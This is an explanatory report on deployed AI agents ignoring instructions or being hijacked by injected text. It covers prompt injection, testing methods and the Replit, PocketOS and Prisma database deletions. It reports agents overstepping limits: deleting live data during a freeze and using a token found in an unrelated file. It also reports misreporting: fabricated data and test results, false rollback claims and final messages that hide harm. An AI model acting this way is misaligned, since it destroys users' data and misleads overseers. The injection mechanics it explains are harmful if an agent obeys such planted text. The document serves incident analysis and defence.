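# Incidents in which deployed AI agents ignored instructions or were hijacked by injected text, 2024 to 2026

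## How agents receive instructions, and how they are tested before release

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses which tools to call and acts on the results. A coding agent edits files and runs commands, an email assistant reads and sends messages, and a browser agent fills in forms. Between 2024 and 2026, such agents became ordinary commercial products. During that time, it became public that some agents had deleted data their users had told them to leave alone, and that others had carried out instructions an outsider had planted in an email, a calendar invitation or a code repository. Both failures stem from how text reaches the model, which also limits what testing before release can reveal.

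### The agent loop

The software around an agent's model is called the harness. It supplies the tools, checks permissions, runs commands and manages the context, which is all the text the model reads when it chooses its next step. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and other agents work in much the same way.

1. The harness assembles a prompt. It contains the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, perhaps including a rule never to delete mail without asking), descriptions of the available tools, and the user's request.
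2. The model reads the prompt and outputs a request for a tool call, here to list the unread messages.
3. The harness runs the call and appends the result, the text of the messages, to the prompt.
4. The harness sends the whole prompt, now longer, back to the model. The model may request another call, such as opening an attachment, and the cycle repeats.
5. When the model outputs an ordinary message with no tool call in it, the loop ends and the user sees the answer.

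A single request can set off hundreds of tool calls, and every model has a maximum length of text it can take in. When a conversation nears that limit, Codex compacts it by replacing the older parts with a shorter version. If the shorter version omits a rule that the user typed an hour earlier, the model no longer receives that rule. Codex sends the developer's base instructions separately, so compaction mainly risks losing what the user said during the conversation.

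Each item in a Codex prompt carries a role (system, developer, user or assistant, from highest to lowest priority). The role indicates how much weight the content should have, but it doesn't block lower-priority text from influencing the model. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C points out that a language model has no internal division between instructions and data. It only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far.

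The model therefore receives the rule about deleting mail in the same stream as the user's request, the messages, and any error the tools return. If the mailbox is full and the task seems to call for clearing it, the model may break the rule. If a message contains a sentence phrased as an instruction, nothing in the model's design prevents it from treating that sentence as an instruction.

### Written instructions and enforced controls

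A written instruction is a rule that the model receives as text and can fail to follow. An enforced control is a limit that software outside the model applies, such as a mail credential without permission to delete, or a confirmation box that the harness shows before any deletion. Codex uses both. The harness confines shell commands to a sandbox (a restricted area of the machine), and a message in the prompt describes the sandbox to the model. Bolin notes that the sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool. Tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits.

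*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how the two compare. It rebuilt about a hundred reported incidents offline and ran five current models on them. Written rules held most of the time. In the eight rebuilt incidents where the original agent had broken an explicit rule, two of the models caused no harm and the other three caused harm in 23% to 30% of sessions. But in situations where a model had already failed repeatedly, it still caused harm in 67% to 80% of sessions when the user's message restated the rule. When a simulated user had to confirm actions, the five models caused no harm in any of 135 sessions.

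That last result probably overstates how well confirmation works, because the simulated user approved only what the task called for, whereas a real person facing the fortieth dialog of the day may approve anything. GPT-5.6-luna also finished a smaller share of its tasks under confirmation: 7 of 27, compared with 94 of 234 with no defence. Enforced controls such as allowlists and spending caps can also check for the wrong thing. Under these controls, GPT-5.6-sol caused harm in 6 of 154 sessions, and in 17 of 76 when the researchers varied the action so that it no longer matched the form the check looked for.

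### Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that the model treats as an instruction. Attacks on agents are usually indirect, meaning that the attacker never touches the system but writes something the agent will later read. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it. The software developer Simon Willison named the problem after SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs an attacker's input as a command. Programmers can fully prevent SQL injection by passing input to the database in a form it will never execute. David C doubts that language models will ever have an equivalent fix, and recommends designing the system so that a model that follows injected instructions can do little damage.

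Willison also separates prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which users talk a model into something its developer forbids. In an injection the user is the victim. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to send data out.

Exfiltration means moving private data to a place an attacker can read, and it can be very hard to notice. If an agent's reply includes an image, the user's device fetches it from a web address, which can contain the stolen text. Some of these attacks are zero-click, meaning they require nothing from the victim beyond ordinary use of the product. Aim Labs demonstrated this in 2025 with EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot.

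An email assistant can have all three capabilities in the trifecta, since it can read a private mailbox, strangers can write to that mailbox, and it can send mail. Removing any one of them prevents data theft. Vendors have usually responded to reports by blocking the route for sending data out. The trifecta doesn't cover attacks that delete files, because those don't require sending data out.

Users often create the combination themselves through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to outside tools and data. According to the official documentation (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the host application gathers tool descriptions from every connected MCP server, meaning a program that offers tools this way. It makes the descriptions available to the model and feeds the results of each call back into the conversation. Every server therefore adds text to the context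 through both its descriptions and its results. A server can also change its list of tools during a session.

Reports of such flaws usually include a CVE number and a CVSS score. The CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number identifies one publicly catalogued flaw; EchoLeak's is CVE-2025-32711. The CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) score rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10, based on how easily an attacker could exploit it and how much damage would follow. A high score does not mean that anyone has exploited the flaw.

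### Three levels of testing

People who speak of "testing an agent" may mean quite different things, depending on how much of the finished system is running.

| Level | What runs | Who can run it | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model test | The model in a generic harness with simulated tools | The model's developer, or anyone with access to the model | Effects of a particular product's interface, permissions and default settings |
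| Product test | The model inside the shipped software | The vendor, or outside researchers with an account | Effects of one customer's credentials, data and extra tools |
| Deployment check | One customer's own setup, or a close copy | The customer, or someone the customer hires | Failures too rare for a small number of runs, and anything the vendor changes later |

Most published figures come from model tests. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes how to test for prompt injection. The agent gets a legitimate task, but the data it must read contains an attack directing it to a different one. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task, and the attack success rate is the share of attacks that succeed. Developers run such tests before release. Anthropic reports its results for Claude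 Opus 5 in the system card, the technical document it publishes with a model. Outsiders can run tests too. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public competition in which over 400 participants made more than 250,000 attempts, and at least one attack succeeded against each of the 13 models.

A model's test results can vary greatly with the setting. According to VentureBeat's report on the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, all 200 attacks in a restricted coding environment failed. When the same model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6% with 200 attempts. Results can also depend on the product's interface. Wang and colleagues found four injection attacks that depended on the interface rendering an image in the agent's reply.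 A test harness that doesn't display images would record the same reply as harmless text.

For that reason, Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats an agent evaluation as a test of the model and harness together. The harness's effect seems to vary with the type of failure. Wang and colleagues ran two shipped coding agents, Codex CLI and Claude Code, through ten rebuilt cases of destructive actions. Each agent caused harm in 3 of 30 sessions, close to the 3 and 4 of 30 for the same models in the researchers' plain harness. But the researchers had the products skip their approval prompts, so the comparison leaves out one of the main protections a product can add.

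Neither test covers the customer's own environment. Only the company itself can find out whether its test suite connects to its live database. Wang and colleagues attribute 75% of the variance in harm rates to differences between the rebuilt incidents and 2% to differences between the five models. Five current models are a narrow sample, and older ones would probably differ more, but the result suggests that customers learn fairly little about accidents from knowing which model an agent uses. On injection, Willison similarly argues that vendors cannot protect users who combine tools themselves.

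### Small failure rates and many tries

Model outputs vary from run to run, so a test gives a rate and a single pass proves little. Suppose an attack, or an accident, has probability p on each try. The chance that it fails to happen on one try is 1 − p. If the tries are independent, the chance that it fails to happen on all n of them is (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one occurrence is

1 − (1 − p)^n

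If an agent fails in 1% of runs and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one failure in 100 runs is 63%. Most testers would not see the failure in a dozen runs, but it becomes likely with modest use.

By the same arithmetic, Wang and colleagues calculate that an agent with zero failures in 30 sessions could still have a true failure rate of about 11%. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), a study of repeated runs on identical prompts, found failures that one to three runs per prompt would not reveal. Test results are even less informative about deployment, where, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), a model often handles orders of magnitude more queries than its testers sent, and the mix of queries may be more dangerous.

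Repeated attempts are often not independent, so the formula can be far off. CAISI tried five injection tasks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. Starting from 57%, the formula predicts practically 100%. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives 2025 success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred, where the formula predicts 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred. The likely reason is that success rates vary widely between cases. If an attack always works on four tasks and never on a fifth, the average is 80% after one try and still 80% after a thousand. When cases differ like this, using the average rate in the formula overstates the risk. An attacker who learns from each failed attempt has the opposite effect, because later tries are then more likely to succeed than the first.

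Accidents also seem to cluster in particular situations. Wang and colleagues took 208 harmful sessions and had the same model choose its action at the harmful step five more times, with nothing changed. They classed only 14 of the 208 as rare slips. The model usually repeated its mistake, so rerunning one scenario many times is a poor substitute for testing many scenarios.

Attacks succeed much less often against current models. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes success rates of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5, compared with 16.5% within 15 for the best model from any other developer. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports Anthropic's figure of zero successful attacks across 129 browser scenarios. If each scenario counts as one independent attempt, the true rate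 could still be nearly 3%, and the result covers only the attacks the testers tried.

### Real harm, demonstrations and agents' own accounts

Public reports include both harm to actual users and attacks that researchers carried out on shipped products to show that they were possible. Researchers usually document how a demonstrated attack works, but a demonstration does not show whether criminals have used it. When real harm is reported, the cause often remains uncertain because the logs are private. Wang and colleagues catalogued 72 incidents that caused real-world harm and 89 demonstrations. The causes of the two groups barely overlap, with prompt injection accounting for 76 of the demonstrations and 2 of the real-world cases. However, the catalogue depends on public reports, so it would not include data thefts that nobody noticed.

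News stories often explain the cause of a real incident by citing the agent's own account, which may be a long apology explaining why it broke the rule. Such an account is weak evidence of the cause. When a user asks an agent why it deleted something, the harness adds the question to the context and the model continues the text. The answer is a plausible continuation of that context, which includes a question that usually presumes guilt, and nothing checks the answer against the computation that led to the deletion.

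Agents' reports of what they did are unreliable, and their explanations of why are even less reliable. In sessions where Wang and colleagues found harm, the agent's final message omitted or denied it in 77 of 136 cases for Gemini 3.5 Flash and in 18 of 49 for GPT-5.6-luna. Replit's coding agent, which deleted a production database during a code freeze in July 2025, also misreported its actions. The transcripts don't support agents' later claims that they had known better, either. Wang and colleagues had another model read 164 harmful sessions, and in none of them did the agent's text name the hazard before the harmful step, although in 64 an earlier tool output had shown it. An agent's text may leave out part of what shaped its choice, so this doesn't settle whether the model had noticed the hazard. Wang and colleagues therefore judged harm from the final state of files, databases and sent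 mail, and looked for causes by changing one element of a session and running it again.

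## Replit's agent deletes a database during a code freeze (July 2025)

Replit is an online service for building software. Users describe an app in ordinary language, an agent writes the code, and Replit supplies the database and publishes the result. This is known as vibe coding. In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted the live database of an app belonging to Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs SaaStr, a community for founders of business-software companies. Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing. He got the data back within about a day.

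### The trial

Lemkin posted about the project on X almost daily, and most of the public record comes from those posts. According to Gil's *Replit’s AI Agent Wipes Company’s Codebase During Vibecoding Session*, the first was on 11 July, and Lemkin's goal was to have a working app within 30 days. He was delighted at first. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) reports that he had a prototype within hours, and that three and a half days into his latest project he had spent $607.70 on top of his $25 monthly plan.

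Gil reports that by day four the agent had overwritten parts of the app while fixing bugs, produced false reports and put invented people into the database. It had also written a second, fake algorithm that made the app appear to work. By day eight Lemkin was complaining that the agent hid bugs behind fake data and misreported the result of a unit test (an automated check of one piece of code). One status report wrongly described almost all systems as working, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*.

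To protect the project, Lemkin gave the agent standing instructions in the project's replit.md file to make no changes without explicit permission and to show every proposed change first. He also declared a "code and action freeze". A code freeze is a period when a software team agrees not to change its code, usually to keep a working version stable.

On day nine, 18 July (day eight by Gil's count), Lemkin returned to the project and found the data gone. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes the exchange that followed. Lemkin asked whether the agent had deleted the entire database without permission during a freeze, and it answered yes. It said the lost data covered 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, and quoted a directive to make "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". When Lemkin asked it to rate the severity, it answered 95 out of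 100.

The agent also falsely told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that Replit's rollback feature could not restore databases. On 19 July he posted that the rollback had worked, and he went back to building.

The next day he wrote that nobody could enforce a freeze in apps like Replit. Seconds later, by his account, the agent violated another freeze. He also found there was no guarantee that the agent would run a unit test without deleting a database. In a video he described a 4,000-record database of fictional people and said he had told the agent eleven times in capitals "not to do this". The Register quotes this remark right after the mention of the fictional people, but a later article on Lemkin's site, SaaStr, connects the eleven warnings to the freeze. It therefore isn't clear how many times he had repeated the freeze instruction.

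### The command and what prompted it

In its account of the deletion, the agent named one command, `npm run db:push`. `npm run` executes a script that the project defines, in this case one called `db:push`. In projects built with Drizzle, a database toolkit that Replit uses, a script with that name normally compares the tables declared in the code with those in the database and alters the database to match. Developers routinely run it on a test copy. It destroys data when matching the code requires dropping a table or column. Console & PC Gaming, a small gaming site, reports that the agent described dropping the production tables and leaving empty ones in their place, which would be consistent with running such a script.

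By the same account, the agent ran the command because the database "appeared empty", though a database full of contacts should not look empty. Perhaps the agent's query failed or went to the wrong place, and the agent then wiped good data while trying to repair a fault that didn't exist. Or an earlier step may have already removed the data. The public evidence doesn't show which happened. As The Stack notes, Lemkin never posted his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, and Replit does not appear to have published its logs.

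The agent also wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", and many headlines repeated the word "panicked". But its answers in that conversation were unreliable even on simple facts. It was wrong about the rollback, and it claimed to have destroyed "months of work" in a project that was nine days old. The command it named is probably more reliable than the motive it gave, because it could have copied the command from earlier tool calls in its context. This is an inference that nobody outside Replit can check.

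According to heise online, Lemkin had apparently switched from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 to the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 shortly before the deletion, for cost and performance reasons. No one has shown that the switch made a difference.

### What Replit confirmed

Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, replied publicly on 20 July, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. He confirmed that the agent "in development deleted data from the production database", but not most of the details that made the story famous.

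| Claim | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|
| The agent deleted live data while doing development work | Masad |
| Development and live versions of the app used the same database | Lemkin, and Replit when it announced separate databases |
| The agent lacked the internal documents it needed | Masad |
| Backups existed and a restore was possible | Masad, and Lemkin, who got his data back |
| A freeze was in force when the deletion happened | Lemkin, with screenshots; Masad acknowledged complaints about freezes in general |
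| The agent fabricated data and test results on earlier days | Lemkin, partly from the agent's own admissions |
| The command was `npm run db:push` and an apparently empty database prompted it | The agent only |
| The database held 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies | The agent, with Lemkin repeating the figures |

It is also unclear how much work Lemkin lost. heise online reports a loss of around 100 hours, but SaaStr and TechTarget both give 100 hours as the time he had spent building the app. Since the restore worked, the figure probably describes the whole project, and he probably lost less.

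### Why the freeze did not hold

Replit had no freeze setting. Lemkin's freeze was only a written instruction in the chat and in replit.md, and no software checked the agent's commands against it. The agent quoted the rule in a later answer, so the text had reached the model by then, but this doesn't prove it was in the context when the command ran.

Replit used the same database for preview, testing and production, heise online reports. When the agent broke the freeze, it therefore deleted Lemkin's live data. On SaaStr, Lemkin asks "Our fault?" and says he never imagined the databases would be the same. The agent's session must also have had credentials that could alter or drop the live tables, since otherwise the database would have rejected the command.

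If the agent had been working on a separate test database, it could have broken the freeze with the same command and emptied only the test copy. Lemkin would still have had reason to distrust the agent, but his contacts would have been safe.

The product also gave him no way to consult the agent during the freeze without leaving it able to edit files and run commands. SaaStr lists the lack of a planning-only mode among the causes.

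### The argument over blame

Some commentators blamed Lemkin. The Stack called the affair a storm in a "vibe-coded teacup" and suggested that he had failed to read the manual, a charge that the security blog flyingpenguin took up. Replit's quick-start guide did state that a rollback also reverts database changes. Replit (2025) had announced the feature two months earlier, in release notes dated 16 May. A few days after that, Soto (2025) explained it in *Replit App History*, published on the site of Neon, the company that supplied Replit's databases. Each checkpoint recorded the state of the database along with the code, and Neon typically kept the history for up to seven days.

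Lemkin more or less conceded this, telling Fortune that he would now challenge the agent's claim about the database instead of relying on it. Reading the guide would have spared him the hours between the deletion and the recovery, but it would not have prevented the deletion. The guide was also less clear than the critics claimed, because it described rollback as affecting the "development environment". A reader who assumed, as Lemkin did, that live data was stored elsewhere could reasonably conclude that rollback wouldn't affect it. In an app with paying customers, going back to a checkpoint would also erase whatever they had entered since that checkpoint.

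The other criticism was that Lemkin had trusted an experimental tool with live data. This also has some merit, since by day nine he had watched the agent invent records and ignore instructions for most of a week and had kept using it. The Stack thought "production" was a rather grand word for a pet project, and heise online reports that Lemkin himself called it a demo app, although the deleted data was real.

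However, Lemkin had built the whole app on Replit with Replit's own database, according to a Fast Company article quoted in Universidad de Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. This criticism suggests that he connected an untested tool to his company's existing systems, but the agent's access to live data came with the product. Replit advertised itself as "the safest place for vibe coding" and, as The Register notes, promoted the story of a customer with no coding skills who had built software with it. Customers like that can't be expected to ask whether their test and live databases are separate.

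Masad called the deletion "unacceptable", wrote that it "should never be possible", and didn't blame Lemkin. That seems like the right standard for the product, and separating test data from live data was ordinary practice in software long before agents. But his wording makes the deletion sound like more of a malfunction than it was. In July 2025, Replit gave each app a single database, so any agent that ran a destructive command during development could destroy live data.

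Replit had also anticipated the problem. Soto's article from May links to a post in which Replit lists separate development and production databases among the safety features it was introducing. The same post describes sandboxing the agent at the operating-system level so that it could not accidentally erase key files. Replit was therefore already putting an enforced control on files while the one for databases was still to come. The company bears most of the responsibility for the deletion. Lemkin bears some because he kept going after a week of warnings and relied on what the agent told him about recovery.

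### Replit's fixes

Masad said his team had worked over the weekend to begin separating the databases. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes the separation as a beta feature that provides a dedicated development database by default. Replit states in its current documentation that the agent cannot modify the production database and can access live data only through a read-only copy that Replit keeps up to date. This restriction is enforced, so the agent cannot write to the live tables directly.

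The agent can still affect live databases indirectly. When a user publishes a new version, Replit applies the agent's changes to the development database's structure to the live database as well. If the agent has removed a column, publishing deletes that column and its contents from the live database. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user try them on a copy, and waits for approval. This is much safer than the old arrangement, but the last check now depends on a user who may not know what a dropped column means.

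The protection also seems to cover only databases that Replit manages. Users can store credentials for an outside database in their project, and the separation would not prevent an agent from writing to it with those credentials. Some older apps stayed exposed too. Under the previous system, copying an app also copied its database connection, so both apps and their published versions used the same data. Replit shut down those shared databases on 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after the incident.

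Replit released the planning-only mode as Plan mode in September 2025 (Replit, 2025). Users can discuss and outline work in it, then switch to Build mode to carry out the work. Replit's *Plan Mode* states that planning will not change the app's code or data, and Tessl describes the mode as a "read-only relationship" with the agent. If the harness withholds the editing tools in Plan mode, a user can enforce a freeze by staying in it. Once the user switches to Build mode, a freeze is again only an instruction in the chat. Before the release, Lemkin wrote on SaaStr that the mode would not truly enforce a freeze. To do that, Replit would need a project lock that blocks all changes in every mode until the user removes it.

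The rollback that saved Lemkin's data already existed, so part of the fix for restores was to give the agent better information. Replit's *Doubling down on our commitment to secure vibe coding*, published after the incident, describes both the checkpoints and a change that helps the agent consult Replit's documentation. With the documentation, the agent is more likely to answer questions about recovery correctly, but it may still get them wrong.

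According to Replit's current guide, a rollback leaves the database unchanged unless the user selects an extra option, which covers only the development database. To restore live data, the user must now run a separate point-in-time restore, which returns the production database to an earlier moment. The rollback Lemkin used would not bring his contacts back today, though it would also be much harder for the agent to delete them.

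### A test that would have caught it

A product test for this failure needs Replit's default settings and a database whose contents the tester knows exactly. It could run as follows.

1. Build and publish a small app, fill its live database with made-up contacts, and save a copy.
2. Declare a freeze in the chat and in the project's instruction file, in the words a customer would use.
3. Introduce a fault that makes the contact list look empty, such as a query to the wrong table, and ask the agent why the page is blank. The agent can answer without changing anything, but a database change will look like an obvious repair.
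4. When the agent stops, compare the tables and rows with the saved copy, whatever its final message claims.
5. Ask the agent whether the user can recover lost data, and check its answer against the documentation.

The tester would then vary the fault and the wording of the freeze, and run the same tasks without a freeze to check that the agent can still do useful work. Wang and colleagues later recreated this incident and others.

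Nobody has published how often Replit's agent broke code freezes, so it's hard to say how quickly such a test would have found the problem. Lemkin's case became news because it went badly, so his experience may not be typical. Still, he reported repeated violations within a few days, including one that came seconds after he had complained about the last. If the agent broke a freeze in even 10% of sessions, a test of 30 independent sessions would have had a 96% chance of catching at least one violation.

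A much simpler check would have found the underlying hazard without running a model. An engineer could have opened a development session, used the agent's credentials to change one row, and looked for the change in the published app. Because the two shared a database, the change would have appeared every time. A model developer's score for avoiding destructive actions could not have revealed the shared database, because the tests behind such scores don't use Replit's databases.

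Replit does not appear to have said which tests it ran before release. According to Gil, Masad promised a postmortem, but the company does not appear to have published one, so the reasons no test stopped the release must largely be inferred. The shared database was a design choice. Thom explains in *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit* that a single database had made changes simpler but caused problems with deployments. Replit was already announcing separate databases in May, so its engineers would have learned nothing new from a test that exposed the sharing. Most likely, the company accepted the risk while it built the replacement, perhaps counting on rollback to limit the damage.

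Whether the agent would obey a freeze may have gone untested for a different reason. A freeze wasn't a feature of the product, so there was no specification to test against. Customers knew the practice from ordinary software teams and typed the instruction into the chat. Replit could have learned from their complaints that they expected a freeze to work. Masad replied that the company had heard the "'code freeze' pain loud and clear", which suggests that Lemkin was not the only one to complain. It is not publicly known whether any of those complaints reached Replit before 18 July.

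## A Cursor agent deletes PocketOS's database and backups (April 2026)

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent working for the company deleted its live database with a single request to its hosting provider, Railway. The agent was part of the code editor Cursor and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Unlike Replit's agent nine months earlier, it had not been told to leave the database alone. The deletion caused real harm, although Railway recovered the data after a weekend.

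### From a staging task to a deleted volume

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published his account on X the next day, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was working in the staging environment, a copy of the system where developers test changes. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a Railway volume, the storage that holds a database's files.

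The agent needed an API token to delete the volume. An API token is a string that a program presents in place of a password. The agent searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains, but it also permitted deleting volumes. The agent sent the request, and Railway's API required no confirmation before deleting the production database and the backups kept on the same volume. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

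On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old, so he spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some recent PocketOS customers no longer had accounts in the restored database, although the payment system was still billing them.

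Railway's response confirms the central facts. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume, and that the API deleted the volume immediately. Railway and Crane had opposite interests in assigning blame, so their agreement on these facts is good evidence for them. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

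### Conflicting reports on the task and the recovery

Crane describes the task only as routine. Some retellings add details that are probably wrong. Java Companion, in *How Claude Deleted a Production Database in 9 Seconds*, calls it a database migration, which Crane never mentions. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, says the agent found a key for Amazon's cloud service, but Crane and Railway both describe a Railway token.

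Accounts of the recovery differ more. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), whose summary is AI-generated, lists "significant data loss". The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup's Entire Database in 9 Seconds* reports that Railway restored the data within an hour on Sunday evening but that a three-month gap remained. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back, and Crane posted that Railway had "recovered the data (thank God!)". The three-month gap probably comes from Crane's first post, which he wrote while PocketOS was running on the old backup.

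Clauday's *Cursor + Opus 4.6 wiped a production database in 9 seconds* reports a final loss of 46 minutes of data but gives no source. A small loss is plausible, since any backup predates the deletion, but neither Crane's update nor Railway's post mentions it.

The agent also didn't delete all the backups. Railway warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and PocketOS could no longer restore them. But Railway separately kept off-site copies for disasters such as a data-centre failure, and according to The Deep Dive it used these for the recovery. Crane evidently didn't know about the off-site copies. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible.

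### General rules that did not name the action

Nobody at PocketOS had told the agent anything about volumes, and it had only general rules to follow. When Crane asked for an explanation, it quoted a profane instruction never to guess and a rule against "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly requested them. Crane says the wording is consistent with Cursor's documented system prompt and his project's own rules.

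Read literally, the second rule doesn't cover the deletion. Git tracks versions of code, and deleting a volume at a hosting company is not a git command. Most engineers would see that the reason for the rule applies even more strongly to a database. The agent made the same point, but only after Crane asked why it had broken the rules.

A model can follow the rule against guessing only if it recognises that it is guessing. The agent wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the environments shared the volume. If the model treated this assumption as fact, it could have deleted the volume without noticing any conflict with its rules. This would fit the transcripts that Wang and colleagues examined, in which no agent named the hazard before the harmful step. But the assumption is known only from the agent's explanation, which The Verge's *PocketOS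 maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advised readers to treat with scepticism. The agent may instead have picked the wrong volume without assuming anything about staging.

Better obedience would therefore not necessarily have prevented the deletion, because an agent that follows every instruction can still destroy live data if it is wrong about which data it is touching. The model's clearest mistake was deleting the volume without asking. Nobody had told it to delete anything or given it that token for the task, so it should have stopped and asked even if the volume had held only staging data.

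### Who was responsible for what

Several parties could have prevented the harm or made it much smaller.

| Owner | Fault | Likely result without that fault |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Used a token it had found and deleted a volume without checking what was on it | No deletion |
| Cursor | Had no effective check on the request | No deletion, if a person had read the request and refused it |
| Railway's API | Deleted the volume immediately, although the dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo the same action | Crane could have undone the deletion |
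| Railway's token page | Did not make clear how much the token could do | PocketOS might have chosen a narrower token or stored it elsewhere |
| PocketOS's token storage | Left the token in a file the agent could read | The agent would have needed another credential |
| PocketOS's backups | Had no recent copy outside Railway | With daily copies, the loss of about a day's data |

Cursor's share of the responsibility is the hardest to judge. Crane quotes its documentation as saying that guardrails can stop commands that would destroy production environments, but nothing stopped this deletion. However, the agent sent it as an ordinary web request, which a filter for dangerous shell commands could easily miss. Crane's post doesn't make clear whether he had allowed Cursor to run commands without his approval.

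A commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, quotes a later post in which Crane says the agent was in Plan Mode. Cursor markets that mode as read-only until the user approves a plan, so if Crane is right, Cursor's failure was much more serious. Crane doesn't claim this in his long account, and nobody else has confirmed it.

Crane and Railway also disagree about the tokens. Crane wrote that customers could not limit a token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replied that Railway offered tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, and that PocketOS had used the broadest type, which covers the whole account. He conceded that the page for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious.

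Crane was therefore wrong about environments and projects, but he seems to have been right about operations. Among the tokens that customers create for their own scripts, Abdelwahab describes none that can change domains but not delete volumes. A project token for the production environment might have been just as dangerous. One Hacker News commenter assumed from the agent's explanation that PocketOS's staging and production systems shared a volume. If they did, a token limited to staging might also have been able to delete it. Railway's post doesn't address that possibility.

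### "Advisory, not enforcing"

Crane concludes that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing", and that the limits have to be in the API, the token system and the code that handles deletions. Many commenters on Hacker News blamed him for the incident. They said he had left a production credential where an agent could find it, kept no independent backup, and then written a long post blaming everyone else. An account in Crane's name replied that the company had followed Cursor's rules, thought it had protected its API keys, and trusted the backups of a widely used provider.

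Crane is right that system prompts can't reliably restrain an agent. Both rules the agent quoted were written instructions, and nothing outside the model enforced them. But that means the company running the agent, in this case PocketOS, has to restrict which files and credentials it can reach. Even a token that could only manage domains would have let the agent take customers' sites offline.

The critics are most convincing about the backups, because a three-month-old copy would also have been inadequate if a disk had failed or an employee had made the same mistake. They are less convincing about the token, because Railway admits that customers could easily create one with too much access. PocketOS's carelessness also doesn't excuse Railway for offering an API that deleted production data irreversibly when its own dashboard did not. Railway could protect every customer by changing that one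 behaviour, so it seems fair to blame it most for how bad the incident became. The model and PocketOS bear more of the blame for the deletion itself.

To prevent such deletions, Crane wanted a confirmation that an agent could not complete by itself, such as one sent by text message or email. Commenters objected that an agent would answer any confirmation the API returned, and that requiring a person would stop ordinary scripts from deleting anything. Crane's proposal avoids the first problem, but it would still block those scripts.

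Railway chose instead to delay deletions through the API by 48 hours, as it already did in the dashboard. It also delays deleting the backups. Scripts keep working, and the customer has two days to notice a mistake. But the delay can cause confusion. In August 2026, a customer writing as meirelon in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* saw deleted volumes still listed, concluded that the deletions had failed, and repeated them. An agent could make the same mistake, so the API's reply should state that the deletion is pending.

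Abdelwahab also recommends connecting agents through Railway's own MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. An agent with a shell can still call the older API if it finds a token on disk, which is how the PocketOS deletion happened, so his claim that the server makes it "not possible for an agent to go rogue" is too strong.

### Later reports from July and September 2026

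A similar confusion between live and disposable data reportedly occurred with Claude Opus 5, a newer model than the one PocketOS used. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates it to 28 July. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes a developer who was reworking a personal website and had given Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, direct access to the live database.

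The agent used Prisma, a database toolkit, to compare versions of the database's structure. To do this, Prisma empties a temporary "shadow" database and rebuilds it from the project's saved migration files. The agent gave Prisma the address of the live database instead. Prisma reset all 22 tables, including users and reviews, and two tables disappeared entirely because the outdated migration files didn't include them. The agent then stopped and told the developer what it had done. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

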